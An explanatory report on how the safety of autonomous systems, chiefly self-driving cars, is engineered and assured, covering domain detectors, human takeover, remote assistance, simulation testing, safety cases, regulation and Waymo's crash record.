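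*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop, concludes that most deployed systems work under substantial constraints on their surroundings, the people they deal with, or both. Its examples include a maintenance robot on a fenced solar farm and DAISY, a robot that helps hospital staff decide how urgently to treat emergency patients. Clinicians supply DAISY's rules, but its developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients. The report's conclusion is the workshop participants' judgement, illustrated by case studies, and not the result of a survey. The participants regard many of the constraints as sensible engineering choices, but a good record under such constraints is weak evidence of how a system would perform without them.

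### Detecting the edge of the domain

A restriction protects people only if the machine can detect when it is about to violate the restriction. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers must therefore assure the detector that determines whether the machine is inside its operational design domain (ODD).

A car can easily check whether it is inside its geofence, using satellite positioning and a map, and whether it is still daytime, using a clock. Weather is harder to check, although the car can measure rain directly and infer fog from the shorter range of its lidar. Limits such as "no roadworks" are the hardest to check, because the car has to recognise roadworks with the same learned perception that the restriction was meant to protect.

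Even a fairly good detector can use up the whole allowance for fatal accidents. Suppose a car that is not designed for fog meets it once every 10,000 miles, the detector misses it one time in 100, and one in 100 of the resulting drives through fog ends in a death. The death rate from fog alone is then

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per mile,

or ten deaths per billion miles, about the average for American drivers from all causes.

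The system also has to detect unsuitable conditions early enough. A car at 70 mph could travel more than 600 metres in the 20 seconds it might need to find a safe place to stop. Unless it can detect a fog bank from that far away, it will have to finish stopping in fog. Its designers therefore have to make the emergency stop work in conditions where they don't allow normal driving.

### One guard for each set of conditions

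A backup guard that has to work everywhere tends to intervene too often and too abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with its own conventionally engineered and assured guard. The guard for dense traffic could use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. The guard for an open highway could look further ahead, using cameras and image processing without AI, and slow the car gradually. A detector would identify the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

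Bloomfield and Rushby expect this design to improve safety while causing fewer false alarms and less disruptive interventions. Engineers would draw the boundaries around what each guard can reliably detect, so the boundaries need not follow the usual categories, such as city and motorway.

The main weakness is that every guard now depends on the detector. Suppose the traffic guard can detect obstacles up to 40 metres away. If the detector selects it while the car is travelling at 70 mph, the guard will brake 37 metres too late. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that engineers might manage it without AI, or with AI they can credibly trust. That is plausible when speed and a map are enough to tell the conditions apart, but less so when the difference is a wet road or a crowd leaving a stadium. Micro-ODDs are still a proposal, and they don't help with hazards that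 none of the guards covers.

### Why people make poor backups

Designers often have a machine hand over to a person when it reaches the limits of its domain. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified the problem with this while studying industrial plants and flight decks. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can, then leave people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

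These tasks are harder than the original job, and the operator has had less practice. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a plant may control it like a beginner. The automatic system usually hands over because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who has to take over while reading a newspaper has a few seconds to get a feel for the road.

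The automation can also hide a developing fault. If a car's steering software compensates for a slow leak in a tyre, the driver may not notice the leak until the software can no longer do so.

Monitoring is difficult even for motivated people. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, who had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. She concluded that nobody can keep watching effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

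Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators almost never get to practise. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly add in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* that pilots and air traffic controllers avoid much of this problem because their work keeps them busy. A person who supervises a drone and rarely has to act is more like a plant operator.

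### How long drivers take to respond

Later experiments found similar problems in automated cars. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. By the end, they detected about 30 percent fewer hazards than at the start and responded more slowly.

Other researchers have measured how long drivers need to take over when the car asks them to. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of 129 studies. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes a test of 26 drivers on a simulated motorway, with no emergency. The drivers either watched the road or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over.

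| Measurement | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average across 129 studies | 2.7 s | 85 m |
| Median without an emergency, watching the road | 4.6 s | 143 m |
| Median without an emergency, reading | 6.1 s | 190 m |
| Slowest response without an emergency | 25.7 s | 804 m |

The average is shorter partly because many of the 129 studies used urgent situations, in which people respond faster. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment could probably have responded faster if the situation had been urgent. But drivers who take over quickly may still control the car poorly at first. Merat and colleagues found in a 2014 simulator study that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

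A designer also has to plan for drivers who respond more slowly than average. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The car must drive safely during that time and then stop safely if nobody responds, so a car that meets both requirements barely depends on its driver in an emergency.

Sifakis and Harel call human supervision at Level 3 "a very risky idea". The driver needs enough information and time to understand the situation, and must be able to control the car at the handover. But Level 3 drivers don't have to watch the road, so the criticism applies more strongly to Level 2, where drivers have to notice the software's mistakes unprompted.

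### Help from a distance

Robotaxis have nobody in the driving seat, so their operators provide help remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's staff answer questions from the cars but do not watch the cars continuously, and that a car can reject their advice.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove over four million miles and provided 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents had done nothing else, they could have spent less than two minutes on the average ride, or about 11 seconds per mile, so they can't be driving the whole fleet by remote control, which some critics suspect they do. By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, according to Herger, which would require 93 to 105 agents at the same ratio.

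The Chinese company Pony.ai has gone from one remote safety operator for every 20 cars to one for every 30, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press. Companies have a strong incentive to increase the number of cars per operator. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports a model in which replacing taxis with robotaxis eliminates 57 to 76 percent of frontline jobs. The actual reduction in jobs depends on how many cars each worker can support.

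How often the cars need help is not public. Seven American companies declined to disclose it to US Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office published its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey is a critic of the industry, but most of the figures in the report come from the companies.

Delay is one limit on remote help. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centre abroad, which Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) places in the Philippines, where about half the agents work. Transmitting a question and its answer over the longer link takes half a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels almost seven metres. Understanding the scene probably takes the agent even longer. Remote advice is therefore useful mainly to a car that has stopped or can safely continue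 while it waits.

Driving a car remotely is more sensitive to delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and two of the companies gave worst-case delays of 333 and 500 milliseconds. Tesla allows its staff to drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, but did not provide delay figures. Waymo told Congress that some of its American staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph but had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

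Remote staff also join a scene that is already under way, see only what the sensors transmit and can't feel how the car is moving. In one case the NTSB investigated, a remote agent gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Every company had assured Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that would lead to an obvious collision, but it won't always recognise a wrong answer, because it asks for help with situations it can't resolve itself. A single incident doesn't show how often remote staff give wrong advice that a car follows.

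The third limit is the number of cars that need help at once. Staffing for an average day is inadequate for the days when remote help matters most. If 3,000 cars each called once every two hours for one minute, about 25 agents would be busy on average, and 70 would be plenty. But one event, such as a power cut that disables traffic lights across a city, can make many cars call at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars stranded in the streets. If 300 cars called at the same moment, 70 agents would need more than four minutes to answer them all, and twice as long if each call took two minutes.

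Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they lose contact with their human backup. That is the right response, but it requires the car to be able to reach safety on its own.

### Should people and machines divide the work?

Sifakis and Harel give a figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for aircraft and doubt that engineers will achieve the same confidence in autonomous systems. They recommend limiting the ambition for full autonomy and dividing the work between people and machines, unless new methods can make systems correct by construction.

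How much a human supervisor adds depends on how often there is time to act. Suppose the machine alone would have λ serious failures per hour. If a share f of them come with enough warning, and the supervisor handles a share h of those correctly, the remaining rate is

λ × (1 − f × h).

If half the failures come with enough warning and the supervisor handles 90 percent of those, the failure rate falls by only 45 percent. Even a perfect supervisor could only halve it. Reducing the rate from one failure in a million hours to one in a billion would require the supervisor to prevent 99.9 percent of all failures. Bainbridge's argument also implies that the supervisor will handle a smaller share of the failures that come with warning as the machine improves, because the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

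A supervisor who can't intervene in time adds no safety but can still take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Alexander and colleagues warn that relying on a single responsible operator can lead to "one operator, one site of blame". They accept a person as a safety function only if designers can show that the person will perform it reliably, just as they would for a mechanical part.

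The fatal Uber crash in Tempe partly supports this objection. The human operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. However, the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had given her a monotonous monitoring task and done too little to check that she was performing it, so she deserved some of the blame, but too much of it fell on her. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses part of this problem by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, although the protection can end after a request to take over.

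The objection is convincing when a person must watch a machine and intervene within seconds, but not for every division of work. DAISY suggests diagnoses and investigations to a clinician, who has time to examine the reasoning before deciding. In a driving simulator prototype by Wang and colleagues (2021), a person can warn the automated car about another car that seems about to change lanes by looking at that car and pressing a button. The automated car then includes the warning in its plans. If the person does nothing, it continues as before. Remote advice to a stopped robotaxi works for a similar reason, as long as the car has stopped somewhere safe.

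Bainbridge argued that when failures develop within a few seconds, designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said they should not build the system. Cars on public roads regularly face dangers that develop this quickly, so developers of self-driving cars can't count on human backups to prevent most crashes, though they can use them to resolve confusion and restore service.

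## What can simulation and a safety case add, and who judges them?

Guards, restricted routes and remote helpers reduce risk, but a developer still has to show that the finished car is safe enough. Road testing alone takes too long to show this before launch, so developers also test their software in simulated traffic, where they can repeat a rare danger thousands of times a day without hurting anyone. They combine the results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

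### Simulator, scenario generator and monitor

Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system. Their test set-up has three programs. In each cycle, the simulator sends every simulated road user data on what is nearby, collects their moves and calculates the next state of the scene. The scenario generator selects the situations the car will face. For example, it might place a pedestrian on a crossing when the car is 30 metres away, then try 25 metres if the car stopped easily. The monitor checks each run against a specification, and the generator can use the results to choose the next test.

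The monitor can catch perception errors that a guard in a real car would miss if it relied on the same sensors as the car. The simulator put the pedestrian on the crossing, so it can give the monitor her exact position, and the monitor doesn't have to detect her.

For this to work, the simulator has to supply a precise description of the scene, such as which vehicle is in which lane. Sifakis and Harel point out that many industrial simulators run on game software, which produces realistic images but was not designed to provide these descriptions.

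### From a traffic rule to a formula

A monitor can only check rules that a computer can evaluate. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a simple example:

∀x (IsVehicle(x) ∧ ∃y [IsPedestrian(y) ∧ InIntersection(x, y)] → Stop(x)).

In words, if a pedestrian y is in an intersection on the path of a vehicle x, x must stop. The formula doesn't specify how soon. Since no car can stop instantly, a monitor that applied the rule literally would fail every moving car as soon as a pedestrian entered the intersection.

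Temporal logic solves this problem with operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"), which can have time limits. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, used a language of this kind to write down 24 Chinese traffic laws. One law allows vehicles that have crossed the stop line to continue when the light turns yellow. Slightly simplified, their formula is

G((light is yellow ∧ car is at the stop line) → F[0,2] (speed > 0.5)),

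which means that the car must always be moving within two time steps. The law only gives permission to continue and mentions no deadline, so the researchers had to choose a number and turn the permission into a duty. They had a sensible reason, because in one test the car hesitated at the line for so long that it crossed on red. Their program searched for situations in which Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, would break the laws. Apollo broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the tests ended in accidents.

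Language models can now do much of the work of translating driving laws into formulas. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had several models write formulas for sections of Virginia's driving code. Their system finds sequences of events that some formulas allow and others forbid, and returns these to the models for revision. For each final formula, reviewers looked at one sequence that it forbids. For 89 of 106 laws, most reviewers agreed that the law forbids the sequence too.

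This check can't reveal behaviour that a formula wrongly allows. For example, Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit, but the formula expresses this with F ("eventually") and no time limit. A driver who blocks an ambulance and parks at the kerb an hour later would satisfy it.

Saha and colleagues found that the main obstacle was vocabulary. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists behaviours such as speeding and following too closely, but the models had only one ready-made term for all of them, so the result was G(¬aggressive driving). This formula is correct but leaves someone else to define aggressive driving.

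### Why a simulated mile is not a road mile

Sifakis and Harel object that people currently treat a low accident rate per simulated mile as nearly a guarantee of safety, even though simulated miles are not equally informative. Simulating 50 metres with a child behind a parked van may reveal a fatal fault that a million miles on an empty motorway may miss.

Simulation is efficient when developers choose the situations carefully. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, 1,000 simulated runs of it provide as much experience of it as a billion miles on the road. But those runs cover only that situation. To turn the results into an accident rate, developers also need to know how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

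The simulated pedestrians, cameras and tyres are also only models of real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something in a simulation and its counterpart in the world. If the simulation is easier than reality, for instance because it omits camera glare, it creates false confidence. If it is harder, perhaps because its tyres have too little grip, engineers waste time on failures that would never happen in reality.

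Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor images and driving behaviour. Many researchers may therefore have made simulated images look more like photographs without showing that a car passes and fails the same tests in simulation and in reality.

### When simulators disagree

Researchers can compare simulators with each other more cheaply than with reality. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, only 47 percent of the failures they found also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators at once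 raised this to 70 percent.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, simplified simulators with slower, more detailed ones on 592 scenarios. The two types agreed on whether the car passed in 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another. Almost all of this agreement was on passes, and they agreed on a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios.

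The difference was greatest when a slower car cut in ahead. Six searches with the simplified simulator, totaling almost 3,700 tests, found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed, while searches with the detailed simulator found about 129 failures each. One likely reason is that the simplified simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, so perception can't fail.

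The researchers then trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only for doubtful scenarios. In the same amount of time, this method found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. But when they reran a sample of pedestrian tests that the car had passed in the simplified simulator, it failed 20 percent of them in the detailed one.

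None of these figures measures the gap between simulation and real roads, which could be smaller or larger. But they suggest that simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a test track, but they can't reproduce millions of simulated passes there.

### How much have the tests covered?

For ordinary software, testers can measure coverage as the share of the code their tests execute. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which may run the same code for every image. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a complete list of requirements and situations to cover.

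*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) treats the road layout and traffic pattern as one dimension of the problem and the positions and movements of the road users as the other. Even one layout can produce an enormous number of tests. The pedestrian scenario in *SimFusion* has three adjustable quantities: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. With ten values for each, there are 1,000 combinations, which take about eight hours to run at 30 seconds per test. A motorway scenario with ten adjustable quantities has ten billion combinations. Each detailed test took about five minutes, so running them all would take around 100,000 years.

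Testers therefore run a sample of scenarios and assume that the car behaves similarly in those between them. If it stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, they expect it to stop for one at 30 metres. Li and colleagues call a system rational if passing a harder test implies passing easier ones. They also want determinacy, meaning that if a car completes a manoeuvre, it can also complete it from any intermediate point. Most of the eight open driving systems they tested lacked these properties. A car might brake for a pedestrian at 20 metres but keep going at 30 because it calculates that it has time to pass first.

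Tests can also give the wrong result. A false rejection occurs when a car fails a test that no car could have passed, for instance because another vehicle swerved into its path too late for braking to help. If the test is too easy, the result can be a false acceptance. When a car drives through a green light, for example, the tester can't tell whether it noticed the light. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and recommend designing driving systems to be rational and determinate from the start.

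### A small safety case

Simulation results are one kind of evidence among several, and someone has to explain what all the evidence together justifies. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual structure of a safety case. It consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false; evidence, meaning facts such as test results; and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

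For example, the claim that a car does not hit pedestrians at crossings is too vague to test. The developers first make it more precise by claiming that, in daylight on streets with a 25 mph limit, the car hits a pedestrian in at most one of every ten million encounters at marked crossings. They then divide this claim into four sub-claims and give each a share of the permitted collisions. The numbers are illustrative.

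| Sub-claim | Collisions allowed per 100 million encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian in time | 5 | Recorded and simulated encounters |
| It then decides to stop | 2 | Proofs about the planning software, scenario tests |
| The brakes respond correctly | 1 | Brake tests and failure data |
| The car stays within its operational design domain | 2 | Tests of its light sensor and map |

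The argument is that the car can hit someone only if at least one sub-claim is false in that encounter. The total is therefore at most 5 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 10 collisions per 100 million encounters, or one in ten million. Adding the shares is valid even if the failures aren't independent, for example because several have a common cause.

Suppose that another neural network labelled the pedestrians in the recorded encounters. If both networks overlook people in dark clothes, the test will not count these people as missed. This doubt removes the reason for believing the first sub-claim, although it doesn't show that the car is dangerous. The developers could respond by having people relabel a random sample of the recordings. If the sample contained many overlooked pedestrians, they would have to withdraw the claim.

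### From the whole car to the detector

The first sub-claim has to become a requirement that the detector's developers can use. Suppose only one late detection in ten leads to a collision, because in the others the pedestrian stops or the car still slows enough. The detector can then be late in at most 50 of every 100 million encounters, or one in two million.

Pai's method for airport signs extends this to single images. Suppose the same rule applies to pedestrians, so the car must detect the person in at least six of 12 images and is late if it misses seven or more. If p is the chance of missing the pedestrian in one image and errors are independent, the probability of a late detection is

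sum from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result is one in two million when p is about 5 percent. A requirement like this seems easy to test. Pai calculates that about 26,000 independent samples are enough to estimate an error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9 percent confidence.

However, successive images are not independent, so Pai allows the formula only for setting the requirement, which engineers must then verify with realistic image sequences. Suppose a network detects almost everyone in every image but never recognises wheelchair users, who account for one encounter in 1,000. It misses people in only 0.1 percent of images, which is 50 times better than the requirement, but it fails to detect the person in time in one encounter in 1,000, which is 2,000 times too often.

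The safety case therefore needs a requirement for whole encounters, with separate results for groups such as wheelchair users. Showing directly that the detector is late in no more than one encounter in two million would take six million encounters without a late detection. If a backup guard stopped the car in 99 percent of the encounters that the detector missed, the detector's limit would rise to one in 20,000, and 60,000 encounters would be enough. The developers would also have to show that the guard detects wheelchair users.

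### UL 4600, AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

Developers can take part of the safety case's structure from UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It lists the topics that a safety case must address and many pitfalls to consider, and it requires an independent assessment. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them. For the crossing, it is mainly useful for reminding developers of what they may have forgotten, such as road users who don't look like typical pedestrians.

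AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, deals with the learned component. It starts from a safety requirement for the whole system and guides developers through setting requirements for the network, preparing its data, training and verifying it, and installing it in the finished system. Each stage produces part of the argument. In the example, developers using AMLAS would have to justify how many wheelchair users the training and test data contain.

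Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, addresses the quality of the reasoning. It restricts arguments to a few standard steps, such as dividing a claim into parts or making it more precise. Each step needs its own justification, for example that the four sub-claims cover every way the car can hit someone. It also requires authors to look for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false or unsupported, and to record how they resolved them. The three can be used together, but following all of them does not show that the numbers in a case are right.

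### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The best-known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The people who prepared the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years.

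Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a source of doubt and propose systematic challenge as a remedy. Reviewers can write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. For the crossing, they would look for a way the car could hit a pedestrian while all four sub-claims are true. For example, a child might run out from behind a parked van five metres ahead. The car detects the child at once, decides to stop and brakes correctly, but it needs 13 metres to stop from 25 mph. The case lacks a fifth sub-claim, that the car slows down when something blocks its view of a crossing.

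Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which defence officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in the team's own argument templates. They acknowledge that combining the remaining doubts into a single level of confidence is still a research problem. In practice, engineers often just judge that the doubts no longer matter, and this judgement is open to the same bias. Challenges to a safety case are therefore more convincing when they come from people who gain nothing from its approval.

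### Checking the case in service

A safety case is a prediction, and data from a fleet in service can show that it was wrong. UL 4600 calls for developers to define safety performance indicators to detect such errors. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case.

Suppose the crossing case predicts that a moving car will come within one metre of a pedestrian in at most one of every 100,000 encounters. In a million encounters, the developers should expect at most ten of these close approaches and, at the claimed collision rate, 0.1 collisions. If the fleet records 30 close approaches, they will know that some part of the case is wrong, probably before a car has hit anyone.

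The main difficulty is that a car can't report a breach if it never detected the pedestrian. Developers can partly solve this by analysing recordings with slower, more accurate software and having people check a sample. They should also count breaches only when the car is moving, because pedestrians often squeeze past stationary cars.

Developers can use the same indicator to test their simulators. In the emergency-braking test in *SimFusion*, a car fails if it is still moving when it gets too close to the pedestrian. If a developer's simulator predicts one such failure in 100,000 encounters and the fleet has one in 10,000, the simulation is too easy.

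### After a software update

Developers also have to revise the safety case when the car changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found this work largely manual, costly and prone to error. The paper proposes linking each claim to its evidence and to monitors that reopen the claim when an assumption fails. After an update, an impact analysis classifies each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.

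If the developers replace the pedestrian detector, for example, the claim about the brakes remains valid, but the claim about detection needs new evidence. The claim about planning is uncertain, because the planning software may have been tuned to the old detector's delays. The developers can concentrate on those two claims instead of repeating everything.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the design stage, for a hypothetical robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Their software updates parts of the argument when certain verification results change, but it can't decide whether a new road test is adequate. Lee and colleagues point out that when a product is built on another company's AI model, the model may change without the product's developer knowing. They suggest that outside validators check safety cases and that a shared registry store the approved versions,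 so regulators can compare them and trace changes.

### Who decides that the case is good enough?

| | Cars in the United States | Cars in Europe | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before launch | The manufacturer | A national approval authority | The aviation authority |
| Main basis | Federal vehicle standards | Tests, documents and audits | Review of the design as it develops |
| Power after launch | The regulator can order a recall | The authority can withdraw approval | The authority can ground the fleet |

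American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The regulator, NHTSA, does not approve a model before it goes on sale, and federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors rather than how well software drives. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

The federal government plans to fill part of this gap. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would seek comments on "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and on tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026). He aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA also wants to remove requirements written for human drivers, such as mirrors and manual brake pedals.

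Morrison wants objective standards, so that manufacturers know for certain whether a vehicle complies. This would make self-certification more meaningful and leave less room for persuasive but weak arguments. But developers can tune a car to pass a published test, and a fixed set of tests covers only a small part of an open environment. Regulators could reduce these problems by varying the tests and requiring a safety case, but an assessor would then have to judge whether the case is convincing.

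European authorities use both approaches. Under type approval, a manufacturer needs permission before selling a model. For automated driving, the authority or a technical service working for it examines the safety documentation, audits the manufacturer's safety management and runs tests. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving also requires a safety case and monitoring in service. Reviews before approval give outsiders a chance to find errors before launch, although they depend on the manufacturer for most of the evidence.

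Aviation authorities are involved earlier and also approve significant design changes, but they can't examine everything themselves. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. One of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

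Aviation doesn't yet have a complete set of rules for learned components. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Pai notes that this guidance does not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from an aircraft's safety targets, the step illustrated above with the pedestrian detector. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI, which also focus on systems that support people rather than replace them. European and American industry committees are writing a joint standard for learned components, but it was still unpublished when Pai wrote in 2025.

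## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate how often its cars crash when operating without a driver. The data are strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on similar streets. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, and they leave out failures that don't cause a collision.

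### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that other people caused.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
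|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The 95 percent figure is based on only three crashes. A fleet that averaged between 0.6 and 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

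Waymo's cars do best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 404. They do less well in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169. Those 88 are almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to stop someone driving into the back of it.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes in police records by official estimates of the distance people drive. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. They adjust the "any injury" category for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. They also adjust for where in each city Waymo's cars drive. For example, if human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown,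 the fair benchmark is five.

### The IIHS study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the incident was too minor to count as a crash, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot.

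The researchers then read the remaining 736 reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of them (22 percent). Sixty-four of those 159 involved a Waymo without a driver.

Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver in that time, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, not counting freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

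The table compares both sets of results by city, in crashes per million miles.

| City | Injury crashes to June 2026, Waymo / human (Waymo) | Reduction | Police-reportable crashes to 2024, Waymo / human (IIHS) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | 71% |
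| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% | Not studied | |

Austin's result in the IIHS study comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so little data, the true rate could be anything from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its newer figures don't suggest that the city is an exception.

Waymo's injury rate barely varies between cities, but its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, so the size of the reduction depends mostly on the benchmark. The San Francisco benchmark is disputed. IIHS data from Teoh and colleagues give human drivers there a rate of only about 1.3, a fifth of Waymo's figure. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS data include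 Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it depends on getting the weights right. Even against the lower IIHS figure, Waymo's injury rate would be about half that of human drivers.

### What could bias the comparison

| Difference | Effect if uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Companies report nearly every crash, while drivers often don't | Robotaxis look worse |
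| Robotaxis work more in dense districts | Robotaxis look worse |
| Robotaxis drive more on slow streets | Robotaxis look better |
| Robotaxis are newer than the average car | Robotaxis look better |
| Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside | Robotaxis look better on injuries |

The adjustment for unreported crashes increases Waymo's apparent reduction in injury crashes only modestly, from 74 percent to 82 percent.

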